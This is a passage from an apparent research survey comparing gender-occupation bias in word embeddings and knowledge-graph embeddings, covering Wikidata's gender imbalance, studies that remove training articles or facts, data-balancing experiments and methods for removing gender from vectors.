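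The sampling left few women to test. Of the 3,763 occupation facts in the test set, only 1,020 concern people whose gender is also in the sample, and 149 of those are about women. Eight occupations had more than 100 facts each in the test set, and Schwertmann and colleagues merged the rest into "other", making nine categories.

The graph-only models were TransE, DistMult and RotatE. The text-reading model, SimKGC, uses two copies of BERT, a language model that Google pre-trained on books and Wikipedia. One copy turns the person's description and the relation "occupation" into a vector, and the other turns the description of each candidate occupation into a vector. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. Schwertmann and colleagues tested a basic version of SimKGC and an extended one that trains against more kinds of false answers. Each model's prediction was its highest-scoring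 answer.

In the table, "first answer correct" covers missing tail entities of every kind, not only occupations. The other figures are averages over the nine categories.

| Model | First answer correct | Men's minus women's share of predictions | Precision, men and women | Recall, men and women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 32% | 0.51 | 0.043 and 0.042 | 0.09 and 0.05 |
| DistMult | 22% | 0.47 | 0.043 and 0.047 | 0.109 and 0.108 |
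| RotatE | 23% | 0.32 | 0.041 and 0.044 | 0.08 and 0.05 |
| SimKGC, basic | 60% | 0.57 | 0.49 and 0.45 | 0.32 and 0.41 |
| SimKGC, extended | 60% | 0.54 | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.31 and 0.43 |

Both versions of SimKGC have larger gaps than any graph-only model on all three measures. Schwertmann and colleagues conclude that gender bias tends to be higher with the language model and suggest that the additional text is responsible. However, each gap has a problem as evidence of bias.

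The gap in shares of predictions does not measure demographic parity, although it is meant to. Schwertmann and colleagues' formula compares the percentage of men who receive a given prediction with the percentage of women who do, but their published scores give the shares of men and women among the people who receive it. This is why the two figures for each model add up to 1. Because 85% of the test facts are about men, a model that ignored gender would have a gap of about 0.7, and so would a model that got every answer right. SimKGC's gap is larger than those of the graph-only models, and therefore closer to what either of these models would have.

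The small precision and recall gaps of the graph-only models are also weak evidence, because those models hardly ever identified the right occupation. A program that answered "other" for everyone would have an average precision of 0.043 for men and 0.047 for women, and a recall of 0.11 for both. DistMult's results are almost identical. Schwertmann and colleagues acknowledge that the graph-only models predict occupations inaccurately. The scoring may be partly responsible, since it counts a prediction as wrong if it names a true occupation that is in the training data.

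SimKGC has higher recall for women than for men. The gap depends heavily on very few people, as the numbers for each occupation show. The last column is for the extended version.

| Occupation | Men | Women | Women's share of test facts | Women's share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 274 | 34 | 11% | 15% |
| Writer | 58 | 11 | 16% | 25% |
| Lawyer | 72 | 6 | 8% | 12% |
| Actor | 34 | 13 | 28% | 33% |
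| Footballer | 31 | 1 | 3% | 8% |
| Poet | 21 | 7 | 25% | 40% |
| Novelist | 19 | 14 | 42% | 42% |
| Screenwriter | 26 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| Other | 336 | 63 | 16% | 12% |

The average gives every category equal weight, so the single female footballer determines a ninth of the women's average recall. If the model identified her correctly, she alone added 0.11 to that average, which exceeds the men's by 0.09 in one version and 0.12 in the other. There are no female screenwriters, and standard software counts recall as zero for an empty category, which lowers the women's average.

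Averaging can also hide bias. The published gaps are differences between men's and women's averages, so a 0.3 gap favouring men among lawyers would cancel a 0.3 gap favouring women among novelists.

In the last column, women's share of the predictions is at least as high as their share of the facts for all eight named occupations, so there is no sign that SimKGC exaggerates the male majority in them. The percentages are rough, however, and 20% of predicted screenwriters could be one woman in five predictions.

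### Text, size, accuracy or pre-training

SimKGC differs from the graph-only models in several ways, so the comparison cannot show which difference matters. Size is the least likely explanation, because the graph-only models are larger. They store at least 512 numbers for each of 1.4 million entities, or more than 700 million in total, while SimKGC's two copies of BERT have about 220 million.

Accuracy probably explains much of the difference, because a model that is nearly always wrong has little room for a gap in precision or recall. It does not explain all of it, since the two versions of SimKGC are equally accurate but have recall gaps of 0.08 and 0.12. However, the test includes so few women that the difference between those gaps could be chance.

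Text is a plausible cause, though perhaps not through stereotypes. A Wikipedia biography usually states the person's occupation in its first sentence, and SimKGC reads the first 50 tokens of the description. The model may often only need to match "American novelist" to the right entity. *Bias in Bios* removed this kind of sentence, so its classifiers had to infer the occupation from weaker clues, and gender could influence the answer more.

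In *Pre-training and Diagnosing Knowledge Base Completion Models*, Kocijan, Jang and Lukasiewicz (2024) pre-trained three graph models on 30 million facts that software had extracted from English Wikipedia. These models build an entity's vector from the words in its name, so they can make predictions about names they have never seen in a graph. The researchers gave the models incomplete facts such as "Mary, is, ?" and 50 occupations to choose from, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men, according to American employment statistics.

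The predictions often followed gender stereotypes. Some stereotypes persisted even after the researchers added contrary evidence, for example that Mary repairs cars. The models' word vectors initially came from GloVe, so Kocijan and colleagues retrained two of the models with random word vectors, but the bias remained. A graph model can therefore learn stereotypes from facts extracted from text, without a language model like BERT or biased word embeddings.

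That result makes text a credible source of bias in general, but it does not show how much text contributed to SimKGC's gaps. A better test would train SimKGC with and without BERT's pre-trained weights, and with and without the sentence that names the occupation. It would also need far more than 149 facts about women.

### Comparing the text and graph results

Women are a minority in every category of Schwertmann and colleagues' test, so if the pattern found in biographies held, recall would be lower for women in all of them. Average recall was higher for women with SimKGC but lower with TransE and RotatE. Das and Soni used true and false positive rates to sort occupations into gender-dominated and gender-neutral. None of these graph studies reports how the recall gap varies with the share of women in each occupation, which is the main result for biographies.

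The datasets also cover different people. Women are 38% of the attorneys and 49% of the poets in the web biographies, but 8% of the lawyers and 25% of the poets in Schwertmann and colleagues' test. The biographies come from websites crawled between 2014 and 2018, whereas Wikidata includes many historical figures. A fair comparison would predict the same people's occupations once from their graph facts and once from their biographies with the job title removed.

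### Whether vector measures predict unfair results

Research on word embeddings gives mixed evidence on whether gender bias in an embedding predicts unfairness in systems trained with it. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* strengthened and weakened the gender associations in word2vec and fastText embeddings and measured the bias in each embedding with WEAT. It then used the embeddings to train systems for hate speech detection and for coreference resolution, which means working out whom a word such as "she" refers to. Overall, the only significant positive correlation between WEAT and unfairness was a moderate one for word2vec in the coreference task. Some of the correlations for hate speech in Spanish were negative.

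Katô and Miyao (2024) point out in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that WEAT and the coreference test measured different things. The WEAT lists covered careers and family, or science and the arts. The coreference test covered particular jobs, in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients." A biased system does better when the pronoun fits the stereotype. Katô and Miyao repeated the experiment with 45 embeddings, using the jobs from the test as WEAT's target words. The correlations rose to 0.83 to 0.91, compared with −0.22 to 0.11 for the original lists. For gender bias in hate-speech detection, the correlations stayed low even with matched lists, ranging from −0.14 to 0.33.

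A caveat to the high correlations is that Katô and Miyao also used the matched lists, with similar words added, to alter the embeddings. Their experiment shows that changing how strongly job words lean towards "he" or "she" changes how a coreference system treats those jobs, but not that WEAT would predict which of two ordinary embeddings leads to fairer results. Even at a WEAT score of zero, the coreference system performed better on the stereotypical sentences, by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

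In occupation prediction, a weaker gender association in the word vectors can accompany a less fair result. Prost and colleagues removed the gender component from the GloVe vectors of neutral words, including the names of occupations, but kept it in words such as "she" and "he". A projection test would then show no gender association in the occupations. But when they trained a classifier on the *Bias in Bios* data with these vectors, the average gap in true positive rate rose from 0.091 to 0.119.

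Prost and colleagues explain that about 95% of the words in a biography are neutral. The stray gender components of these words had obscured the clear signal from the pronouns, so removing those components made the person's gender easier to detect. When they removed the gender component from every word and also made the vectors of matched pairs such as "she" and "he" identical, the gap fell to 0.069.

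The closest evidence for graphs is Keidar and colleagues' comparison of gender, language and nationality, which avoids the problem of scale by comparing the attributes within the same embedding. In all four embeddings, the demographic parity gap was largest for nationality and smallest for gender. Fisher's score gave exactly the opposite order in TransE and DistMult, and its order did not fully match in ComplEx or RotatE. Three attributes are too few to settle the question, and demographic parity partly reflects real differences in who holds which job. Still, someone using Fisher's score to find the attribute that most affected the TransE predictions would have chosen gender, which had the smallest gap.

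## Where the associations come from

Gender-occupation associations in both kinds of embedding come mainly from the training data. Researchers have removed small sets of news articles or facts, retrained the vectors and seen the measured bias move in the direction they predicted. The learning method also matters, especially for graphs. In one experiment with two models trained on the same facts, women made up 92% of one model's top candidates for "footballer" but 50% of the other's.

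### The gender balance of Wikidata

In Bourli's copy of Wikidata, 83.56% of the people were men, about five men for every woman. More recent counts are less lopsided. Martel and Villeneuve, in *Using Wikidata to Quantify the Gender Gap in Biographical Resources*, found that 60.3% of the people in the June 2024 version were men, 20.9% were women and 0.09% had another gender. Most of the remaining 19% have no recorded gender. Excluding that 19%, men make up 74% of the people, or just under three for every woman.

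The balance may not have improved as fast as these figures suggest, because the counts probably differ in method. *Wikidata and Gender Equity in Publishing* reports that close to 82% of the people with a recorded gender were men in May 2022. A drop to 74% in two years would be very fast. In *Monitoring the Gender Gap with Wikidata Human Gender Indicators*, Klein, Gupta and colleagues (2016) found that women's share rose by only about half a percentage point a year between 2014 and 2016.

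Wikidata's gender field has also become less complete. In January 2016, Klein and colleagues found a gender for 96.5% of people. *Are knowledge graph embedding models biased, or is it the data* (Radstok, Chekol and Schäfer, 2021) reports a figure of 78% of about nine million people by March 2021. A likely reason is that automated imports created entries for researchers from academic papers' author lists, which give names but not genders. In an embedding, someone with an occupation but no recorded gender still influences the occupation's vector, but has no direct effect on the vectors for "male" and "female".

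Women are also underrepresented in reference works outside Wikipedia and its sister projects. In June 2024, women were the subject of 19.8% of the biographies in English Wikipedia, compared with 11% in the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, 27% in the *Dictionary of New Zealand Biography* and 3% in the official directory of members of the US Congress. Martel and Villeneuve's 2026 update, *Cartographier le fossé des genres dans les ressources biographiques*, covers up to 101 reference works and puts the overall share at between 11% and 12%.

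History accounts for some of the gap, since a graph that covers every century includes many periods in which women could not hold public office or enter the professions. But it doesn't account for all of it, because women were still only 27% of the people born in 1985 in Klein and colleagues' data (5,400 women and 14,664 men).

### Who counts as notable

Most people in Wikidata have a Wikipedia biography, and Wikipedia's notability rules determine who gets one. Klein and colleagues point out that these rules generally require someone to have held a position of power, with a few exceptions such as notable victims. Footballers, bishops, politicians and actors can qualify through their ordinary work, because newspapers and official directories cover it. A receptionist or a nanny usually has to become known for something else, and the entry may then give a different occupation.

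The effect was obvious when Klein and colleagues tried to compare Wikidata with American labour statistics. They replaced Wikidata's roughly 4,000 occupations with more general ones (pastry chef became chef, and chef became cook) until fewer than 500 were left, then matched these by hand to 332 official categories. The matches covered 57% of the Wikidata occupations. Sportsperson and politician, the two largest, had no official counterpart. Many official categories, such as "lodgings manager", had no match in Wikidata.

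For the occupations that matched, the gender ratios in Wikidata and in the workforce were moderately correlated (rank correlation 0.47). This comparison involved no embedding, so a graph can differ greatly from the workforce before any model is trained on it. When the researchers kept only people born in the United States, the correlation was only marginally significant, even though the workforce figures are American. They suggest that people with both a birthplace and an occupation on record are unusually prominent.

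The selection of people for a knowledge graph can create a gender association that does not exist in the workforce. Suppose a country has 10,000 male cooks and 10,000 female cooks, and restaurant critics make 40 of the men and 10 of the women famous. In a graph of notable people, 80% of the cooks will then be men. Every fact in the graph is true, and an embedding that associates cooking with men reflects the graph correctly.

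Editors' habits influence the selection too. Radstok and colleagues found that the most common occupation in Wikidata was researcher, at 20% of people, while only about 2% of Americans have a doctorate. They propose two causes. Availability bias means that editors add what a program can easily import, such as lists of paper authors, and interest bias means that volunteers write about what interests them. Kraft and Usbeck attribute the surplus of researchers to reporting bias, the tendency to mention only what is unusual. Bulk imports are a better explanation, since a program that copies lists of authors does not pick out the unusual ones.

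*Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* (2025) reports that about 80% of Wikipedia's editors are men. It cites work by Wagner and colleagues suggesting that editors tend to favour people from their own group. Beytía and colleagues (2022, cited in Kraft and Usbeck's survey) found that women face higher barriers to getting a biography. But the editors can't be the only cause, because reference works with professional staff cover even fewer women.

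Wikipedia also requires published sources for every claim, and Martel and Villeneuve argue that this excludes women about whom too little has been published. The rule is meant to prevent bias, but it reproduces the press's gender imbalance. *Exploring Wikipedia Gender Diversity Over Time* reports a finding by Asr and colleagues that a group of Canadian news outlets mentioned men about three times as often as women. News text and Wikidata are therefore not independent, and some of the agreement between word embeddings and graph embeddings may come from the same press coverage.

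Zhang and Terveen (2021) found in *Quantifying the Gap* that women were the subject of fewer than 22% of Wikidata's entries about people, but that the entries were of similar quality for both genders. The main problem in knowledge graphs therefore seems to be that fewer women than men have entries.

The gender balance of Wikipedia biographies can change quickly in a single profession. *Women in blue?* (Bayer and Czarking0, 2026) reviews a study of 2,104 female and 3,721 male biology professors at American research universities. Until 2018, the women were less likely than the men to have a Wikipedia biography, but by 2024 they were 25% more likely. Editors from Women in Red, a volunteer project that writes biographies of women, created 78 of the 163 women's biographies added since 2015. Women are 36% of these professors, and at the 2024 rates they would be about 41% of those with a biography.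 A knowledge graph can therefore overrepresent women in one occupation relative to the workforce, even when most of the people in the graph are men.

### What writers choose to mention

An occupation can appear in text even if none of its members are famous. A newspaper can mention a receptionist in a court report, an advertisement or a joke, and each mention contributes to the vector for "receptionist". The main distortion in text is reporting bias, which makes the number of mentions a poor guide to how common something is.

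Suppose a city has 85 male surgeons and 15 female ones. The local paper runs one story about each man but three about each woman, because she was the first female surgeon at her hospital or has spoken about working among men. Women then feature in 45 of the 130 stories, or 35%, although they are 15% of the surgeons. Here, reporting bias overrepresents women in the text relative to the profession.

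How people write about women and men matters, as well as how often. Klein and colleagues report that a 2015 study by Wagner and colleagues found that the large Wikipedias covered women no worse than other reference works did, but that their articles about women focused more on romance and family. Vectors trained on those articles could link women with the home even if Wikipedia covered equal numbers of male and female scientists. A knowledge graph records a scientist's marriage as an additional fact, which doesn't displace the record of her occupation.

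### Removing articles from a corpus

These habits are plausible causes of bias, but they do not show which texts produce it. To find out, Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, estimated how a WEAT score would change if each article were missing from the corpus:

differential bias = bias with the article − bias without it

A positive value means that the article increases the bias. Calculating the value exactly would require retraining the embedding once for each article, and the *New York Times* corpus has 1.4 million articles, published between 1987 and 2007.

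Brunet and colleagues used an influence function, as Du and colleagues later did for graphs. GloVe's table of word-pair counts is the sum of the tables for the individual articles, so removing an article only requires subtracting its table. The influence function then estimates how far each affected word vector would move. To make this fast, Brunet and colleagues held GloVe's other parameters fixed, which let them treat each word separately. They only needed to update the vectors for words in the test, because no other vector affects the score.

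The test compared eight science words, such as "physics" and "NASA", with eight arts words, such as "poetry" and "dance". In the newspaper vectors, the science words were more closely associated with the male terms than the arts words were, with an effect size of 1.14. Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to this bias, 0.07% of the corpus, reversed it.

The change in the score depended on which articles were removed. Brunet and colleagues retrained the vectors after removing sets of articles from the newspaper and from Simple English Wikipedia. The score changed significantly for 38 of the 40 sets with large predicted effects, but for only two of the 36 random sets. The predicted and actual scores had an r² of at least 0.985 in every configuration. *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings* (2021) accepts this as strong evidence that the estimates are trustworthy.

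The evidence is strong for sets of articles, although the estimates tend to understate the change when the bias reverses. It is weaker for individual articles, because the most influential one changes the score by about 0.5%, while retraining on the same text with a different random start typically changes it by about 11%. Nobody could detect the effect of one article by removing it and retraining, so its ranking depends on the estimate alone.

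Most of the titles fit the articles' effects on bias. Obituaries of male astronomers and a list of almost exclusively male scientists elected to an academy increased it. One of the articles that most reduced it was "For Women in Astronomy, a Glass Ceiling in the Sky", about unequal pay and recognition. Although the article describes women's disadvantages, it puts "astronomy" near words for women, and GloVe learns from which words appear near each other. More newspaper coverage of discrimination in science could therefore produce vectors with less bias, even if conditions for women in science had not changed.

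Astronomy is prominent in the list of influential articles partly because "astronomy" is the rarest of the science words, and a few articles can shift the embedding of a rare word. "Hers", the rarest female term, is also common in these articles. A thousand articles can therefore reverse the test score with little change in how the newspaper's other 1.4 million articles portray scientists. The test contains no occupations, so its results apply to "nurse" or "engineer" only by analogy.

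Direct co-occurrence between words explains much of the bias, but not all of it. Some influential articles contained none of the test's science or arts words, only their synonyms and some of the gendered terms. Brunet and colleagues also tried a simpler method that selected articles based only on how much more often words occurred together than chance would predict. In Simple English Wikipedia, removing the ten articles this method ranked as most biased reduced the bias score by 4%, compared with 40% for the ten identified by the influence function.

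The results also carried over to a different learning method. Brunet and colleagues removed the 10,000 newspaper articles that contributed most to the bias in GloVe, less than 1% of the corpus, and trained word2vec on the rest. The effect size of the bias in word2vec fell from 1.35 to 0.11. Because the articles were chosen for their effect on GloVe, this drop suggests that the bias was not specific to GloVe.

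### Removing facts from a graph

Du and colleagues applied the same idea to triples. They estimated how an occupation's group bias (women's average error minus men's) would change if one triple were missing from Freebase.

Facts about people's occupations had the most influence. For singer, they made up 74% of the top 1% of triples whose removal would push the score towards men, and 78% of the top 1% whose removal would push it towards women. These figures include Freebase's reversed copies, which run from the occupation to the person. Most of the facts whose removal would push the score towards men were about women, and most of those with the opposite effect were about men.

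That pattern follows largely from how the bias is measured. The fact that records a woman's occupation trains the model to place her close to that occupation. Without that fact, her error would probably rise, which would raise the average error for women and make the group bias more male. The result confirms that the measure behaves sensibly, but an occupation with no stereotype would give much the same result.

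The importance of occupation facts is also partly due to the method. Du and colleagues' approximation treats each vector separately, so it can measure a triple's effect only if the triple includes the occupation or someone who holds it. If a singer belongs to a choir, her membership can count, but the choir's location cannot, even if it would affect her vector through the choir's. The finding that indirect facts matter less is believable, but the method could not have detected a large effect from distant facts.

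Facts about people with many links in the graph had almost no influence, just as changing such a person's recorded gender has little effect. A single piece of evidence has the most effect on items with the least evidence. This is also true of text embeddings, where a word's vector is easier to change if it is based on few occurrences.

The table compares the two studies.

| | Word embeddings | Knowledge-graph embeddings |
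|---|---|---|
| Source | *New York Times* and Simple English Wikipedia | Freebase |
| What the researchers removed | Articles | Facts |
| Measure of bias | WEAT for science and arts words | Group bias of one occupation |
| Largest influence | Articles on astronomy or containing "hers" | Occupation facts about people with few links |
| Correlation with retraining | Above 0.99 | Above 0.95 |

In both studies, the sets ranged from small to large, and larger sets tend to have larger effects. An estimate can therefore follow the actual changes closely while getting their size wrong, as happened with mathematicians in Freebase. For this reason, the high correlations do not mean that researchers understand the bias equally well in both kinds of embedding. The graph study has the advantage of measuring occupations directly, but the text study has better controls, since it repeated the training with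 several random starts and confirmed the effect in a second learning method.

Both studies change the data while keeping the learning method fixed. They show that the data affect the bias, but they don't show how much the method adds.

### Balancing the data

Radstok and colleagues argue that the bias comes from the data, not the models. They took two small graphs in which men greatly outnumber women, one from Wikidata and one from DBpedia (a graph extracted from Wikipedia), and trained TransE and DistMult on each. For each of five occupations, they took the 100 people each model ranked as most likely to hold it and compared the share of women among them with the share in the data. They reasoned that if a model is biased only when its data are unbalanced, the bias must come from the data.

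The balanced versions were created by adding real women from the full graphs, after an attempt to generate artificial ones failed. This raised the number of women in the Wikidata extract from 717 to 3,610, compared with 4,905 men. The table shows the percentage of women in that extract and in the models' top 100.

| Occupation | Original data | TransE | DistMult | Balanced data | TransE | DistMult |
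|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | 13 | 20 | 17 | 34 | 47 | 49 |
| Writer | 25 | 25 | 28 | 35 | 75 | 61 |
| Actor | 57 | 62 | 50 | 57 | 67 | 63 |
| Footballer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 | 92 | 50 |
| Physicist | 2 | 2 | 5 | 27 | 44 | 58 |

With the original data, the predicted shares differ from the recorded ones by about three percentage points on average, and for most occupations the models predict slightly more women than the data contain. These results give no evidence that TransE or DistMult exaggerates the male majority. However, the models had little room to do so for footballers and physicists, because men already make up at least 98% of both.

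Adding women to the data raised their share of the predictions in every occupation, so Radstok and colleagues are right that the data matter. But the predictions also matched the data much less closely. The average difference grew to 25 points for TransE and 16 for DistMult, always in favour of women. Radstok and colleagues suggest that predicting from a larger set of people produces more random variation, but this can't explain the result for footballers. A random selection of 100 people from a group that was half women would almost never include more than 65 women, and TransE's list of footballers was 92% women.

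The way the additional women were chosen may explain this result. Women were preferred if they had many of the kinds of facts that the extract already used, and were kept only if their facts pointed to entities already in it. The new women may therefore have had more typical entries than the men, which could have made them easier to link to an occupation. If so, balancing the numbers of women and men still left a difference in how typical their entries were.

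The models also produced different results from the same data. In the balanced DBpedia graph, where 57% of the athletes are women, women made up 45% of TransE's top 100 and 22% of DistMult's. The data determine the general direction of the bias, but the choice of model can move the result by 20 to 40 points, so the conclusion that the models do not contribute to the bias is too strong.

### Graphs with a known bias

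Building a graph with a known bias is a cleaner way to separate the effects of the data from those of the algorithm. Bourli generated graphs with 100,000 people and 200 occupations, in which the only facts were each person's gender and occupation. The program labelled each occupation male or female and filled it with people of that gender with a probability of 0.8. Five graphs had equal numbers of men and women, and five had 70% men.

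Bourli then used TransE and TransH to predict which people were most likely to hold each occupation. For a job that was 80% male, more than eight men among the top ten candidates counted as amplification. In the graphs with equal numbers, TransE tended to amplify the bias in the most biased occupations, but TransH did not.

Amplification in this sense does not have to be a mistake. If the model has no information about people except their gender, each man is four times as likely as each woman to hold a job that is 80% male. The best possible ranking therefore puts all the men first, so the top ten are all men and a recruiter who used the list would see no women. The increase from 80% to 100% comes from asking for the likeliest candidates, not from anything false in the vectors.

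In the graphs with 70% men, the models often rank too many men at the top for female occupations as well. The best ranking would not do this if women really were the likelier candidates, so the result suggests that the larger group has a disproportionate effect on training. But with only 30% women, the graphs may not have had enough to fill 80% of every female occupation, so the actual bias in these graphs is less certain than the stated probability implies.

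Bourli repeated the test on Wikidata with the five occupations that have the highest recorded shares of men, such as footballer and politician, and the five with the highest recorded shares of women, such as actor and model. The table shows by how many percentage points the predicted share of the favoured gender exceeded its recorded share.

| Candidates per occupation | Men, TransE | Men, TransH | Women, TransE | Women, TransH |
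|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 2.0 | −6.0 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| Top 20 | 4.0 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Top 50 | 4.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Top 100 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

For men in male-leaning occupations, TransE shows slight amplification, with a few more men than expected at every list length, but TransH includes fewer men than expected until the list reaches 100. For women in female-leaning occupations, both models show amplification in the shorter lists, but it almost disappears by the top 100.

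The largest figures are based on very few people. The top-10 lists for five occupations have 50 places in total, so each place is worth two percentage points. TransE's 16 points represent eight more women, and TransH's −6 points represent three fewer men. The male occupations also have less room for an increase, because a job that is already 95% male can gain at most five points.

The results behind the average for women also vary. In two of the five female-leaning occupations, probably writer and television actor, men were the majority in the records and the predictions made that majority larger. The evidence on gender supports the claim that the first 10 or 20 names for a female-leaning job may include more women than expected from the records. This is narrower than Bourli's conclusion that embeddings reinforce bias in many cases.

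### Why counts are not enough

An occupation's score does not depend only on how many men and women hold it. In Du and colleagues' data, there are 5.7 male animators for every female one, but the score for animator leans slightly female. One possible reason is that the women's careers were more alike than the men's, perhaps because most of the women worked for the same few film studios. The influence method could be used to test this by listing the facts that contribute most to the score, but Du and colleagues do not publish that list for animator.

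Animator's female lean may also be due to chance, since the score is small and training starts from random vectors. When Brunet and colleagues retrained GloVe on unchanged text, the scores varied noticeably, and TransE scores probably do too. Training the model several times would show whether animator leans female every time.

### Which differences each cause explains

Selection by notability best explains why occupations such as receptionist and nanny rank highly only in text. A different algorithm could not make up for people who are missing from the graph. Selection also creates the surplus of men in Wikidata, which is why "actor" can lean female there by one definition of bias and male by another.

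Reporting bias and writing style can explain why an association differs in strength between text and graphs. Newspaper coverage of women in astronomy can weaken the link between science and men in the text, while a graph would record the same women as a few astronomers among many. Neither reporting bias nor writing style can explain why graph models disagree with each other, because those models were trained on the same facts.

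The learning method explains much of that disagreement, including the lack of overlap between Bourli's TransE and TransH rankings. Word embeddings depend less on the method. When Brunet and colleagues ran WEAT on 2,000 random sets of words, the GloVe and word2vec scores had an r² of 0.80. A difference between one word embedding and one graph embedding may therefore come more from the graph model than from Wikidata.

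The occupations on which the literatures agree need a different explanation. Women are the majority of nurses in hospitals, in Wikidata and presumably in the news, so the association would disappear only if selection, reporting habits and algorithms all counteracted it. The same reasoning applies to engineers, most of whom are men. In occupations with a more even mix of men and women, a modest distortion from any of these causes could determine which gender the embeddings associate with the occupation.

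## Attempts to remove gender from the vectors

After researchers completely remove the gender direction from word vectors, a classifier can still predict which words used to lean female and which male. In knowledge-graph embeddings, people's vectors still indicate their gender after researchers delete the gender entries from the graph. Neither kind of embedding stores all its gender information in one place that researchers could remove. The effect on occupations is harder to compare because some methods change the job's vector and others change the person's, and a test suited to one can miss the effect of the other.

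### Subtracting the gender component

Bolukbasi and colleagues remove gender from word vectors in two steps. They begin by neutralising every word outside a list of gender-specific ones. This means subtracting the word's projection onto the gender direction g and rescaling the rest to length 1:

new w = [w − (w · g)g] / |w − (w · g)g|

Suppose the gender direction g is (1, 0, 0) and "nurse" is at (0.6, 0.8, 0). Subtracting the gender component leaves (0, 0.8, 0), which becomes (0, 1, 0) after rescaling to unit length.

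Neutralising alone is not enough, because the words in a gendered pair usually differ in more than gender. If "grandmother" is at (0.8, 0.6, 0) and "grandfather" is at (−0.6, 0, 0.8), the new vector for "nurse" still has a similarity of 0.6 to "grandmother" and 0 to "grandfather". The next step, equalising, replaces the second and third numbers in both vectors with the pair's averages, 0.3 and 0.4, and puts the words at equal distances on either side of zero along the gender direction. "Grandmother" moves to (0.87, 0.3, 0.4) and "grandfather" to (−0.87, 0.3, 0.4), so "nurse" has a similarity of 0.3 to both.

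Equalising also removes some useful differences. A language system should assign a higher probability to "to grandfather a regulation" than to "to grandmother a regulation", and equalising makes the two harder to tell apart. Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested a softer version, which preserved more of the original similarities but removed less bias.

The full method seemed to work well. In a new search for pairs in the Google News vectors, the share that crowd workers called stereotypes fell from 19% to 6%. Scores on three standard tests of vector quality changed by no more than 0.4 points. "Receptionist" was no longer one of the five occupations nearest the softball end of the line between "football" and "softball", but "bookkeeper" still was, because most of its similarity to "softball" lay outside the direction that the method deletes.

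The method also depends on the list of words that keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a classifier to extend their list of 218 gender-specific words to 6,449. In tests on the original list, the classifier had an F-score of 0.63 out of 1, a measure lowered by both missed words and words wrongly included. An occupation added to the list by mistake keeps all of its gender component.

### What remains in the word vectors

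Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the bias was gone or only harder to see. They examined the neutralised Google News vectors and GN-GloVe. Jieyu Zhao and colleagues had made GN-GloVe by changing GloVe's training so that most of the gender information collects in the last number of each vector, which users can then drop.

In one test, they took the 500 most female and 500 most male words by their original projection, excluding words that are gendered by definition. A program then sorted the 1,000 words into two clusters without gender labels. In another test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 words labelled with their original lean to predict the lean of 4,000 others. They also counted how many of each profession's nearest neighbours had originally leaned male, and correlated this number with the profession's original lean.

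| Test | Google News, before and after | GloVe, standard and gender-neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match former lean | 99.9% and 92.5% | 100% and 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy | 98.25% and 88.88% | 98.65% and 96.53% |
| Correlation for professions | 0.747 and 0.606 | 0.820 and 0.792 |

Guessing would give about 50% in the first two rows. Male and female first names still differed significantly in their closeness to career and family words and to science and arts words. This was true in both sets of vectors, although the science and arts result for Google News was borderline (p = 0.047).

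Removing the gender component changes most similarities between words very little because the component is a small part of most vectors. An occupation with the average cosine of 0.08 to the gender direction loses only 0.64% of its squared length. If two such occupations lean toward the same gender and have a similarity of 0.5, the removal lowers it to 0.497. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it stays near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

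The clustering result probably overstates how much stereotyping is left. The 1,000 words include "breastfeeding" and "bra" on the female side and "teammates" and "training camp" on the male side, and any useful embedding would separate these because their meanings differ. The figures for professions are more relevant here. In the Google News vectors, the variance shared by the two measures fell from 56% to 37%, so the subtraction weakened the pattern. In GN-GloVe it fell only from 67% to 63%. Some of the remaining shared variance is also legitimate, since nurses and caregivers do similar work.

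Gonen and Goldberg argue that the gender bias left in the vectors matters more in practice than a word's closeness to "he" or "she". A system trained on a company's past hiring decisions could learn to prefer one group of stereotyped words over another without using a gendered word. This fits Prost and colleagues' finding that neutralising the words in biographies, but not the pronouns, made an occupation classifier less fair.

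*What Does Debiasing Really Remove?* (2026) finds that direct bias, meaning closeness to gendered words, lies mostly in the leading principal component of the gender differences. The associations among other words are spread over many dimensions that do not line up with the main components. Removing more components steadily damaged the rest of the embedding.

*Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes another method, iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, removes the information in the directions that the classifier relied on, and repeats the process with a new classifier. This targets the kind of recoverable gender information that Gonen and Goldberg found, but only where a straight boundary can separate the two genders. Their classifier could draw curved boundaries, so it might still predict gender from vectors that a linear classifier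 can't separate.

### Filtering the vectors of people

A knowledge-graph embedding has a vector for each person, so researchers can try to remove gender from those vectors without changing the occupation vectors. In *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020) used DBpedia data about Americans. The data were so inconsistent that they cleaned 11 relations by hand, which left about 200,000 triples and 44 occupations. A classifier predicted gender correctly for 67% to 68% of people from vectors produced by TransH and TransD, a related but more flexible model.

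Arduini and colleagues state that the embeddings still captured gender after they deleted the gender relations from the graph, but they give no separate accuracy for that test. They show that gender was easier to predict for people with more links, which suggests that it can be inferred from other facts about a person. This supports the earlier doubt about Du and colleagues' measure of individual bias, which changes only the gender entry.

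To hide gender, Arduini and colleagues train two small neural networks against each other. A filter takes in a person's vector and produces an altered one, and a discriminator tries to predict the person's gender from the result. Both work on the same quantity:

λ × mean of |filtered vector − original vector|² + mean of log(probability given to the true gender)

The filter is trained to minimise this objective, so it changes the vector as little as possible while making the true gender look unlikely. The discriminator is trained to maximise it by recognising the true gender. The parameter λ determines how heavily the objective penalises changes to the vector.

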